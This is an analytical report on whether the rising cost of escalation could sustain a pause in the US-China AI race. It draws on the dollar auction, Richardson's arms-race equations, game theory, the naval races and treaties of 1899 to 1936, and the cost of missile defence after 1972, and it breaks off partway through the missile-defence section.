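# Whether the cost of escalation can sustain a pause in the AI race

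## What escalation costs are and how they could stop a race

In an arms race, each side adds to its forces because the other has added to its own. Companies can fall into the same pattern, and so can governments competing over a technology. Suppose two rivals start level, and one spends a billion dollars on warships, or on chips for training AI models. The other spends a billion to catch up, so they are level again, but each is a billion dollars poorer. The next year, both spend two billion. If they stopped on the same day, neither would lose ground and both would keep their money.

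The AI race might stop because it gets too expensive. An *escalation cost* is whatever a competitor must give up or risk to take the next step. If that cost exceeds the benefit, a rational competitor should decline to take the step. The idea is appealing for AI because, although governments can bind companies, nobody can bind the United States and China, so any halt between them depends on each side preferring it. A *pause* is a temporary halt in some defined part of AI development, such as training models above a given size. *Pacing* means developing AI more slowly than possible without halting. Either could rest on a treaty or on *mutual restraint* alone, where each rival holds back because it expects the other to.

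### What a racer pays

Escalation can impose three kinds of cost: resources, accidents and retaliation. Resources include money, chips, electricity and the time of people who could be doing other work. A racer is certain to spend these, and must do so before knowing what they will achieve. Accidents may or may not happen. A shell may explode in its own magazine, or an AI system may act in ways its developers did not intend and can no longer constrain, which the AI literature calls loss of control. The harm may fall on people who had no say in the race. Retaliation is the rival's response, such as sabotage, trade restrictions or an attack. Its size depends on a decision the rival has yet to make, so a state that doubts its rival's willingness to act will expect little retaliation.

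Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would risk retaliation and accidents. If the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival has reason to steal the model or to attack the data centres and chip plants before the project finishes, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike. Racing also makes accidents more likely, because states move effort from control research to capabilities research. Katzke and Futerman reason from stated assumptions rather than from a record of what states do. The nearest thing to evidence is a war game they cite, in which the runners-up regularly turned to military force.

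Any of these costs can lie in the past or in the future, and that difference matters more than the amounts. A *sunk cost* is one that stopping cannot recover. The *marginal cost* is the cost of the next step. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre that it could not resell, and a new training run there would take another $200 million in electricity and wages. The marginal cost of the run is $200 million. A manager who cites the $10 billion as a reason either to continue or to quit is making a mistake, because it is spent either way. If anything, that spending makes the next step cheaper, since the building is already there.

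### Why a high cost need not stop anyone

In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik published a parlour game that isolates the problem. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing.

Bidding starts low, because paying a dime for a dollar is a good deal. Suppose Ann has bid 90 cents and Bob has bid 95. If Ann quits, she pays 90 cents and gets nothing. If she bids $1.00 and Bob gives up, she breaks even, so she bids. Bob now faces a sure loss of 95 cents if he quits, or a loss of 5 cents if he bids $1.05 and wins. From here on, neither can make a profit, but each still prefers bidding to quitting.

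Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, put the choice as a rule. Write V for the prize and p for the bidder's estimate of the chance that a raise will win. Raising beats quitting if

pV − (new bid) > −(old bid), which is the same as p > (new bid − old bid) / V.

Bob's step from 95 cents to $1.05 requires p to exceed 10%, and so does a step from $9.95 to $10.05, because the formula depends on the size of the step and not on how high the bids are. A bidder who follows this rule judges each raise as though it were the last, and can therefore end up making thirty of them.

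People do behave like this. Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, 2011). The psychologist Allan Teger ran the auction many times in classrooms and laboratories, and found that bidding almost always went well past a dollar. Those who bid past it included department chairmen and experts on game theory. According to Costanza's account of the work, bidders initially wanted to make money, but as the bids approached a dollar, they began bidding to save face, punish the other bidder or recover what they had put in. Each felt that the other was driving the escalation, and failed to see that the other felt the same.

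Later results are more mixed. Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra (2016), in *The Dollar Auction Game*, had 48 people in Bari play ten rounds for a prize of one euro. Bids were well above what game theory predicts, but pairs who decided together bid less than individuals did, and experience reduced the escalation. They also mention an earlier experiment in which no escalation occurred, and classroom sessions in which a $20 bill went for $54 and, in one case, $2,000. A euro is a small stake, but penny auctions provide data from people who spent their own money. Each bidder pays a fee for every small bid, and only one of them gets the prize. Augenblick (2016), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, found that average revenue in more than 2,000 such auctions for cash prizes was 204% of the prize's face value.

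O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, argues that the auction is "not innately a trap" and that escalation is a mistake rather than something the game forces on sensible people. Suppose each bidder has $2.50, both know it, and bids move in nickels. Working backwards from the budget, a bid of $2.50 wins because nobody can top it. Anyone who has already bid $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to reach $2.50 and collect the dollar, so challenging a bid of $1.55 is hopeless, and that bid wins too. A bid of 60 cents also wins, because the bidder would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55. The first bidder should therefore open at 60 cents and the other should stay silent.

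That result depends on the budget being known. Leininger (1989) confirmed the result but also showed that in a more general model, escalating bids are compatible with rational play. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, used Shubik's original rules and found many equilibria (patterns of play in which no bidder gains by changing course alone). Some include stretches in which two bidders keep outbidding each other until they have used up everything they stood to gain. The auctioneer collects no more than a dollar on average in any of these equilibria. So rational bidders can waste the whole prize, but an average of 204% requires error or some motive other than money.

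For a race between states or companies, I take O'Neill's case to be the hopeful one only up to a point.

It requires a spending limit that both sides know, and real rivals rarely know each other's budgets. It also ends with one side winning the prize and the other giving up, so it doesn't produce a pause. Finally, the auction's prize has a known value and second place is worth nothing, whereas the second-best warship or AI model is still worth having.

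Costanza's remedy was a tax on new weapons, which he explained through the auction. Let a bidder who raises pay the new bid plus half as much again, while a bidder who quits pays the old bid untaxed. Raising from 95 cents to $1.05 now makes sense only if the chance of winning exceeds 62.5%, where 10% was enough before. The hurdle also climbs as the bidding does, from 22.5% for a raise from 15 to 25 cents. Change one detail and most of the effect disappears. If the quitter owes the tax too, the tax on the old bid is as sunk as the bid itself, and the hurdle is 15% at every level. What counts is how much of the cost a competitor avoids by quitting. (Nobody collects taxes from superpowers, and Costanza called the proposal preliminary.)

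### Richardson's equations

Between the world wars Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist, wrote down a model in which cost does slow a race. Let x and y be the armaments of two states. Then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the rate at which the first state's armaments grow. The term ky is its reaction to the other state's armaments, which is stronger when k is larger. The term −ax reduces growth in proportion to the armaments the state already has, and Richardson called a the coefficient of "fatigue and expense". The last term, g, stands for grievance or ambition, which would push the state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The second equation works the same way, with l for reaction, b for fatigue and expense, and h for grievance.

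The race settles at a fixed level only if ab is greater than kl. If the second state adds one unit of armaments, the first eventually responds with k/a units, and the second responds to each of those with l/b units of its own. Each round of reaction is therefore kl/(ab) times the size of the last. The rounds die out if this ratio is below one and grow if it is above one.

If two identical states have k = l = 0.9 and g = h = 1, both settle at a level of g/(a − k), provided that a exceeds k.

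| Fatigue and expense (a = b) | ab | kl | Level at which each side settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.81 | never |

A modest change in the drag makes a large difference. Lowering it from 1.2 to 1.0 triples the level at which each state settles, from 3.3 units to 10. At 0.8, their arms grow without limit. If the unit of time is a year, two states that start from nothing have about 17 units each after ten years and about 64 after twenty. States that settle remain armed and only stop adding more.

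The condition multiplies a by b, so an uneven burden makes the race harder to stop than an even one with the same total. Suppose fatigue and expense are 1.6 for one state and 0.4 for the other. The sum is the same as if both were 1.0, but the product falls from 1.00 to 0.64. That is below the threshold of 0.81, so the race never settles. The state that hardly feels the expense keeps arming, and the other keeps responding despite its fatigue.

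Richardson's equations were about armaments, and nobody has measured a or k for AI developers, so letting x and y stand for AI capability is an interpretation. On that interpretation, a method that makes capability cheaper would lower a, and enough such methods could turn a race that had been levelling off into a runaway one. The equations also describe how states behave without explaining how they choose. Richardson himself thought of them as an account of what people would do if they did not stop to think, and the states in his model cannot look ahead, fear an accident or offer a deal.

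### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Game theory treats racing as a choice. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In the table below, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
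| A races | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 4 each when they could have had 6 each by holding back. Better information about the other side's plans does not help, at least when they play only once.

In 1903 a British army memorandum set out a choice of this sort about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, it would gain an offensive one. If both did, they would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. In theory, the balance therefore favoured building. Jervis (1978), who quotes the memorandum in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that it never mentions the possibility that neither side builds.

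Now suppose that racing costs 3, and that only a side that races pays it. The cost might be a bill for chips or damage from a rival's sabotage. Subtract 3 from every payoff that a side gets by racing:

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A now does better by restraining too (6) than by racing (5). If B races, A still does better by racing (1) than by restraining (0). This is a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Both sides now prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, so the only reason left to race is fear that the other side will.

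If the cost of escalation is below 2, the game in these tables remains a prisoner's dilemma, because each side still does better by racing when its rival holds back. Between 2 and 4, it is a trust dilemma. Above 4, restraint is the better choice even against a rival who races, so no trust is necessary. Within the middle range, a higher cost reduces how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. At a cost of 2.5, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 50% at a cost of 3 and 25% at 3.5.

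An accident that harms everybody is less effective at deterring a race. If racing by either side does 3 units of damage to both, mutual restraint is again the best outcome, but a side that holds back alone now gets −3 because its restraint no longer spares it the damage. A therefore needs to be 80% confident that B will hold back, instead of 50%. However large the shared damage gets, it never makes restraint worthwhile against a rival who is certain to race. This is a problem for people who want an AI pause, because they often base their case on loss of control, which would harm everybody.

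Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Governments want to race because they assume the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but they argue that the same assumption makes war and loss of control so dangerous that each government should prefer that nobody race. Whether a government holds back then depends heavily on how far it trusts its rival to do the same. In their example, a US government expects a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10%. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a government that thinks the danger is small may still see a prisoner's dilemma.

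Reducing the harm to a side that restrains alone makes restraint easier without adding a penalty for racing. In the trust dilemma above, raising that side's payoff from 0 to 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. Jervis thought that fear of exploitation was the strongest force driving states to arm. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does before responding. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued along these lines that the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while its supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets built the bomb first. For Jervis, the best situation is one in which a rival's cheating does little harm but a breakdown of cooperation does a great deal.

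### "How much?" and "How soon?"

So far each step in the race has been more of the same thing. In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) calls this a *quantitative race*. Each side builds more of the same weapon, and the main question for a government is "How much?", or how much to take from civilian uses. In a *qualitative race*, each side replaces what it has with something better, and the question is "How soon?"

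Huntington, an American political scientist, compared the quantitative race to a marathon of unknown length, which ends when one or both runners are exhausted or when the one about to fall behind pulls out a gun. He compared the qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. A state that lost the last round has every reason to compete in the next, because the new weapon makes the winner's stock of old ones less valuable. Huntington also thought total spending need not grow, because states can move money from the old weapon to the new one.

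Cost therefore restrains a quantitative race more than a qualitative one, because the burden accumulates. But Huntington did not think that rising costs reliably lead to a truce. They strengthen the case for an agreement, while also requiring governments to stir up the public against the enemy to keep the money coming. Eventually, continuing the race may look worse than going to war. Competition in AI is partly quantitative, such as buying more chips, and partly qualitative, such as finding better training methods.

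### Six conditions for cost to sustain a pause

The cost of escalation can end a race by leading one side to drop out, both sides to level off, or one side to attack. A pause that both sides keep is a narrower outcome. The six conditions below are a test of whether cost can sustain such a pause. They draw on the models above, but the set is this report's own. A pause might hold with one condition missing, but then something besides cost is probably sustaining it.

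1. The cost falls on those who decide. A danger to the public moves leaders less than a bill they must pay themselves, and some dangers may even attract them. Katzke and Futerman warn that a successful superintelligence project would concentrate power at home, which the officials in charge of it might not count as a loss.

2. The cost weighs about equally on both sides. In Richardson's equations a heavy drag on one state does not make up for a light one on the other, and Huntington thought much the same of negotiated endings.

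3. The cost rises with each further step. At a constant price per step, Costanza's bidder faces the same 10% hurdle for ever.

4. Stopping together removes the cost. Money already spent on chips fails this condition, and so does the accident risk from a model that people already use.

5. Cheating shows before it pays. *Verification*, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps an agreement, has to give enough warning for the honest side to catch up. A method that finds every violation a year too late would not do.

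6. Neither side can get the next gain cheaply by another route. A limit on chips does little if a better training method draws the same capability from the chips a company already owns.

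## Naval races and arms freezes, 1899 to 1936

Two of Huntington's claims about money can be tested against the naval races of the early twentieth century. One is that rising costs lead to a negotiated end only where they weigh about equally on both sides, since a state that can easily afford the race has little reason to let its rival out of it. The other is that qualitative races, in which new weapons replace old ones, do not normally raise military budgets. The record is unusually good because governments published what they spent on their fleets and argued about it in parliament. In these races, the cost of escalation was nearly always a cost in resources, meaning money, shipyards and men. Governments hardly considered accidents when deciding whether to build, and they mostly retaliated by building more ships.

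### The Hague, 1899

In 1889 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had his officials add up what Europe was spending on its armed forces. They found that seven states had spent about 23 billion francs in six years. Salisbury sent the paper to the German emperor, who was reportedly astounded, but nothing came of it. The German jurist Wehberg (1921) recounts this in *The Limitation of Armaments*, a survey first published in 1914.

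Nine years later the Tsar, short of money, invited the powers to a peace conference at The Hague. According to EBSCO's account of the conference, his finance minister had concluded that a ten-year moratorium could bring the leading military states down to Russia's level. The Russian delegates asked for only a five-year ban on increases in military budgets and in the number of troops kept at home in peacetime. Colonial troops would be exempt. A separate draft would have capped naval budgets for three years. Each cap could be somewhat above current spending, and Russia's, for example, would be about 10% above.

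Germany rejected the proposed arms freeze. Its military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, told the conference that the German people were "not crushed beneath the weight of expenditures and taxes" and that their wealth was growing every year. The Spectator reported that the delegates were stunned and that the proposal was already understood to be dead.

This is Huntington's main example of a rich state turning down a poor one. Germany could afford to keep arming, but Schwarzhoff had other objections too. He argued that a country's defences depend on its railways, its fortresses and the length of military service as well as its troop numbers. Russia already had the largest army in Europe, and under the freeze it could have gone on building railways towards the German border. The freeze would also have conflicted with a German law, already in force, that required the army to grow every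 year until 1902 or 1903. Britain, France and the United States opposed the cap on naval budgets because, they said, a government could not commit its parliament in advance. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Hague Conferences*, the participants, including Russia, were generally unwilling from the start to limit arms.

The delegates then considered freezing the weapons themselves. Ten states, including Germany, Britain, France, Japan and the United States, voted against a five-year freeze on rifle types. The delegates also considered giving up new artillery inventions for a time, "especially for purposes of economy", but no delegation voted for it. They had just rejected a rule that would have let states with older guns catch up to the best existing models, so a freeze would have kept those states behind.

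A proposal to ban automatic rifles also failed. In 1912 a German artillery general, von Deines, wrote in a Berlin newspaper that armies would probably keep their existing rifles for the time being, because each feared the enormous expense of re-equipping several million men. Each also feared that if it moved first, its rivals would learn from the new rifle and build a better one. If he was right, cost was sustaining a pause that diplomats had failed to negotiate. But his article is one officer's opinion, and early automatic rifles were also unreliable, which was reason enough not to buy them. No major army made one its standard rifle until the United States did so in 1936.

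The first Hague conference, in 1899, ended with a resolution calling limits on military spending "extremely desirable". Between 1899 and the second Hague conference in 1907, the yearly arms spending of Europe, the United States and Japan rose from £251 million to £320 million. Germany's opposition prevented the second conference from discussing limits at any length.

### Argentina and Chile

Chile's victory over Peru and Bolivia in the 1880s brought it into rivalry with a prosperous Argentina, and the two disagreed about where their border ran through the Andes. From 1892 both bought guns and warships in Europe and neglected public works to pay for them. In 1899 their presidents agreed to limit further arms spending. The boundary dispute resumed two years later, and both countries began preparing for war again.

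In August 1901 Chile's president told the American minister in Santiago that the burden of its armaments was "abnormal and beyond her capacity", and that the time had come either to use them or to reduce them. The unbearable cost was a reason to stop the race, but also a reason to fight while the ships were new.

Argentina and Chile chose to end their naval race in May 1902, when they signed the Pactos de Mayo with British diplomats mediating. The pacts sent the remaining boundary questions to arbitration and limited both navies. Neither country would take delivery of the warships it had on order, and for five years neither would enlarge its fleet without giving the other eighteen months' notice. The limits did not cover coastal fortifications, or vessels such as submarines if they served only to defend the coast.

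A protocol of January 1903 specified that Chile would disarm one battleship, the *Capitán Prat*, and Argentina would disarm two ships, the *Garibaldi* and the *Pueyrredón*. Disarming meant taking off all the coal, ammunition, torpedoes, light guns, searchlights and boats, and leaving only enough crew to look after what remained. Both governments placed the unfinished ships under the orders of the British king, as arbitrator, and told the shipbuilders not to deliver them without his permission. Cheating would therefore have required the help of a foreign shipyard, and an open withdrawal would have given the other side a year and a half to respond.

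Within a year all four unfinished ships had buyers. Britain paid about £2.4 million for Chile's two battleships, partly to keep Russia from getting them. Japan bought Argentina's two armoured cruisers and used them in its war with Russia a few weeks later. Money spent on a half-built warship is usually lost, but Argentina and Chile could recover much of theirs because other countries were in a hurry to arm.

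Wehberg cites two French writers, Toinet and Picard, who thought the 1902 convention worthless. Picard pointed out that either side could rearm its ships after giving notice. Wehberg notes, however, that both sides kept to the agreement faithfully. The two countries had already agreed to limit spending in 1899, when the financial strain was severe, but that limit broke down in their next quarrel over the border. The 1902 convention came with a way to settle that quarrel, and it lasted its full term.

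The aftermath is less encouraging. Brazil had declined its invitation to The Hague in 1898, saying that it had already sold warships and cut its army. But in 1907 British yards began building it two dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Brazil was not a party to the Pactos de Mayo, whose five-year term was about to expire. Argentina ordered two dreadnoughts in 1910, which it named *Rivadavia* and *Moreno*, the names it had intended for the two cruisers it sold to Japan. Chile ordered one dreadnought in 1911.

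### What the dreadnought did to budgets

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried only heavy guns instead of the mixture on earlier battleships. The design was expensive for Britain, the leading naval power, because it made older warships obsolete. One British naval expert reckoned that Britain had to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28. In 1908 Britain had 63 older battleships to Germany's 26, but its lead in dreadnoughts was only twelve to nine, counting those authorised. Admiral Fisher, who pushed the design through, argued that somebody would build such a ship soon anyway. He was probably right, since the United States had authorised two comparable ships in March 1905.

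Huntington used this episode to argue that a qualitative race need not raise budgets. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04, of which £17.4 million went on shipbuilding and repairs, to £32.2 million in 1908–09, of which £14.3 million did. Both series stop one year too early, but Hansard (1914), the official record of the British parliament, gives the total up to the eve of the war. An answer in Hansard (1911) gives each country's spending on new ships and their guns.

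| Financial year | British navy, total (£m) | British new ships and guns (£m) | German new ships and guns (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1904–05 | 36.9 | 13.0 | 4.3 |
| 1906–07 | 31.5 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| 1908–09 | 32.2 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| 1909–10 | 35.7 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| 1910–11 | 40.4 | 14.7 | 11.4 |
| 1911–12 | 42.4 | 17.6 (estimate) | 11.7 (estimate) |
| 1912–13 | 44.9 | | |
| 1913–14 | 48.8 (granted) | | |

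By 1912–13, Britain was spending 40% more on its navy than in the last year Huntington covers. Parliament's grant for 1913–14 was 52% above that year's spending, and the government asked for about £51.5 million for 1914–15. Higher pay and bigger crews explain almost none of this increase. Total spending rose by £10.2 million between 1908–09 and 1911–12, but personnel costs rose by only £0.3 million (Hansard, 1913). Planned spending on new ships and guns more than doubled.

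Huntington's starting year is doubtful too. Work on the *Dreadnought* began in October 1905, two years into his period, and the sharpest fall in spending came in the same financial year, before the ship was finished. Fisher was scrapping old vessels, and the Liberal government that took office in December 1905 wanted to cut spending. The navy was also running down its stores, a saving it had exhausted by 1909. So the budget fell for several reasons, some of which could not recur.

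Huntington could have defended his claim about qualitative races by calling the years after 1908 a quantitative race in dreadnoughts. In his account, each new weapon starts a fresh quantitative race in that weapon, and he allowed that costs rise when a state keeps up the old force alongside the new. But this defence saves the claim only by definition, and governments face the same costs under either label. Huntington himself explained that the new type of ship gave Germany its chance to compete again. British spending on new construction rose 16% between 1904–05 and 1910–11, and German spending rose 166%, according to an answer by the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, in Hansard (1911).

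Huntington also cited the change from wooden ships to ironclads, during which British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867. But he elsewhere lists 1859 as a year of invasion panic, and by 1867 France had given up the race. The figures support a narrower claim, that replacing one kind of ship with another can be cheap for the first few years, while there are old ships to scrap and before a rival has started to catch up.

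### Churchill's naval holiday

By 1909 mutual suspicion was making the naval race more expensive for both Britain and Germany. The British suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than its published programme, so they authorised four extra dreadnoughts. The suspicion turned out to be groundless. The extra ships cost roughly £2 million each, or about £8 million in total, a quarter of what Britain had spent on its whole navy the year before. In 1911 the two governments agreed in principle to exchange information about their building plans.

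In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, said that Britain intended to keep 60% more dreadnoughts than Germany. German law called for two new ships a year, and Britain would answer with four and three in alternate years. For every ship that Germany added to its programme, Britain would add two. If Germany dropped a ship, Britain would make a proportionate cut. Churchill then proposed that both countries build nothing in 1913. Germany would forgo three ships and save £6 million to £7 million. Britain would forgo five, which Churchill said was more than the German fleet could hope to sink in a brilliant action.

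The two-for-one rule is close to a tax on escalation. An extra ship would cost Germany over £2 million and leave it further behind. Britain's response would cost over £4 million, so the threat was credible only if Britain was willing to spend twice as much as Germany in every round. The budgets made that plausible. The German navy estimates for 1911–12 came to £21.5 million on a basis comparable with the British, according to Hansard (1912), when the British grant was £44.4 million.

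Churchill repeated the offer of a holiday in March 1913 and again that October. The German government had still not replied when Wehberg was writing in 1914.

Unequal savings probably don't explain the refusal. Three ships would have cost about 30% of a year's German navy estimates, and five would have cost about a quarter of a year's British naval spending, though the payments would have been spread over several years. Relative to their naval budgets, the two countries stood to save similar amounts. Germany also had a much larger army to pay for, which if anything should have made it the keener of the two. Huntington claims that equal burdens are necessary for a negotiated end to an arms race. This case is consistent with his claim, but it shows that equal burdens are not enough.

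Churchill recommended the holiday because it would leave the relative strength of the navies unchanged. Germany objected for the same reason, and regarded British overtures as attempts to stop the competition while Britain's lead was greatest. Huntington noticed that the side in front often proposes a holiday, as Russia did in 1899, when it had the largest army. Admiral von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, did say in February 1913 that he had no objection to a ratio of sixteen to ten in battleships. A year later he complained that Britain had built 24 in five years, when it needed only 15 to replace its old ones, and said it was up to Britain to make positive proposals.

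The race nevertheless slackened after 1912, at least on the German side. Germany's planned spending on new ships had already slowed, rising only 3% in 1911–12 against 19% for Britain. Huntington argues that Tirpitz had accepted the British lead and that relations had improved. Germany had also fallen behind France and Russia on land, and Huntington thought that states can seldom afford two arms races at once. Cost therefore helped slow the naval race, but mainly because Germany needed the money for the arms race on land. British naval spending kept rising, and the two countries went to war in 1914.

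### The Washington treaty and its successors

The First World War removed the German fleet and left three naval powers planning to outbuild one another. The United States had begun a programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916. Japan wanted eight of each, and Britain was about to start building four very large battlecruisers. In 1921 Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. The United States spent around $650 million on its navy that year, roughly an eighth of federal spending, and Britain, deep in war debt, budgeted about £82 million.

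In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), some finished and others under construction. The treaty that the three countries signed with France and Italy the following February kept most of his plan. It halted the building of capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, including two new battleships for Britain. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could keep 175,000 tons each. No replacement ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

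The Americans gave up more than anyone, at least on paper. Their new battleship *Washington* was about three-quarters finished when the treaty stopped the work, and in 1924 the navy sank it as a target. Hughes offered to give up a lead that the United States was on course to win, whereas Churchill's naval holiday would have preserved the lead Britain already had.

Japan accepted a lower ratio, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which made it much harder for either of them to fight near Japan. The same conference replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan with a wider agreement and settled, for a time, the powers' quarrels over China. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took about three years to build and was difficult to hide.

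The American navy cost about half as much in 1923 as in 1921, and British naval estimates fell to about £58 million in 1923–24. Some of that drop would have happened anyway as the wartime forces went home.

The powers built other kinds of warships instead. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have, and all three soon began building cruisers of the maximum size. The United States and Japan each converted unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed. Huntington thought that an agreement normally shuts off one area of competition and directs the rivalry into others.

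A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers. Britain wanted many small ones to protect its empire's trade routes, and it believed it needed that number regardless of what other countries built. The United States wanted fewer, larger ships. The London treaty of 1930 set totals, allowing the United States eighteen heavy cruisers, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve, and extended the halt in battleship building until the end of 1936. Meanwhile, Congress had been funding fewer ships than the treaties allowed.

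In Japan, many naval officers found the London terms humiliating. The prime minister who had accepted them was shot by a nationalist and later died of the wound. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. It demanded a common upper limit, which would have given it parity. Britain and the United States refused, and Japan left a second London conference in January 1936. The limits expired at the end of that year.

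Battleships had not become cheaper for Japan, and its finances were, if anything, tighter than in 1922. Huntington argues that the naval ratio had not changed but had become unacceptable to the people who now controlled the country. In February 1936 rebel army officers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had been trying to hold down military spending. Cost cannot restrain a government once the people who worry about it have lost their influence, and in Japan they were losing it to armed officers.

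### Equal burdens and rival explanations

The Washington Naval Conference is the hardest case for Huntington's claim about equal burdens, because it ended a race by negotiation even though the burdens were unequal. The navy took about a third of the budget in Japan and about an eighth in the United States, which also had a much larger economy. Huntington's rule implies that the United States should have refused a freeze, as Germany did when Russia proposed one in 1899, but the American government proposed the halt itself.

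One answer is to measure the burden against what a legislature will pay. In December 1920 Senator William Borah called for Britain, Japan and the United States to halve their naval building for five years, and Congress took up the idea in 1921. Congress could have funded the 1916 programme but was no longer willing to. By this measure the burdens were roughly equal after all, since each government faced a bill it could not easily get past its own politicians or taxpayers. But a legislature's willingness to pay shows mainly in what it does. If the only evidence that the burden was intolerable is that the country stopped building, the claim is not much of a prediction. For Chile there is at least independent evidence in the president's remark to the American minister in 1901, nine months before Chile and Argentina signed their agreement.

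Both of the agreements that held for a full term also came with a political settlement. Huntington thought this essential, because a state that has to give up more of what it wanted must get something in return, and two states that still expect to fight over a border will not leave their ships unfinished. The contrast between 1899 and 1902 in South America supports him, since the financial pressure was present both times but arbitration came only in 1902. But cost may have produced the settlement that then sustained the restraint. Argentina and Chile had been trying to arbitrate their border for years, and they finished when they ran out of money.

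Britain won the dreadnought race, and Germany stopped trying to close the gap. Germany's naval budget flattened out, while Britain's kept rising until the war. A victory like this can be mistaken for mutual restraint if only the loser's budget is considered.

States may also agree to limit weapons they no longer care much about. At the time of the Washington conference, many people, particularly in the United States, thought the battleship was past its peak, and Huntington thought this belief helped the treaty succeed. In 1935 Britain and Germany agreed on the relative size of their navies, which sincere negotiators had failed to do before 1914. Huntington argued that by then the two countries were more afraid of each other's aircraft. They were racing to build bombers and fighters, which the naval agreement did not cover.

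## Missile defence and multiple warheads after 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow, together known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The ABM Treaty banned nearly all anti-ballistic missiles (interceptors that shoot down incoming warheads) and lasted thirty years. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years but let each side put as many warheads on a missile as it could fit. Between 1970 and 1985 the number of Soviet land-based launchers rose by less than a tenth, while the number of warheads on them rose about fivefold.

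The United States and the Soviet Union gave up missile defence in 1972 but kept multiple warheads, much as the naval powers had moved from battleships to cruisers after 1922. But in 1972 the rivals, leaders and date were the same for both weapons, so the different outcomes must be due to the weapons themselves or to how the two governments treated them. Cost here mostly means money, but it also includes retaliation, since each side could answer the other's new weapons with more of its own.

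### The cost-exchange ratio

The *cost-exchange ratio* compares what a defender pays to stop one more warhead with what an attacker pays to add one. If stopping a warhead costs more than adding one, the attacker can offset a defence for less than the defender spent on it, and a defender who expects this has little reason to start building.

In December 1966 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that a light defence of the whole country, with extra interceptors around 25 cities, would cost $9.9 billion. This would buy 2,300 interceptors and their radars, at about $4.3 million per interceptor. If the defence fired two interceptors at each incoming warhead and always destroyed it, stopping a warhead would cost roughly $8.6 million.

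A new intercontinental missile would have cost about $15 million, not counting development. If it carried one warhead, the defender could stop it for $8.6 million and would have the cost advantage. If it carried six, each warhead would cost the attacker $2.5 million, less than a third of the cost of stopping it. The example leaves out decoys. It also makes the defence look stronger than it was, because the short-range interceptors could reach only about 25 miles and the attacker could choose which city to overwhelm.

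McNamara's own figures were less one-sided than this. He asked how much the Soviet Union would have to spend on new mobile missiles to offset each dollar the United States spent on defence. The amount depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten to deter an American attack.

| American deaths needed to deter | Soviet cost of cancelling $1 of defence |
|---|---|
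| 22 million | $0.25 |
| 33 million | $0.50 |
| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $1.25 |
| 66 million | $1.67 |

A Soviet government that insisted on the result in the bottom row would have had to outspend the United States. But McNamara warned that the American defences would probably cost 50 to 100% more than estimated. If their cost doubled and the cost of the Soviet missiles stayed the same, the last figure would fall from $1.67 to 83 cents.

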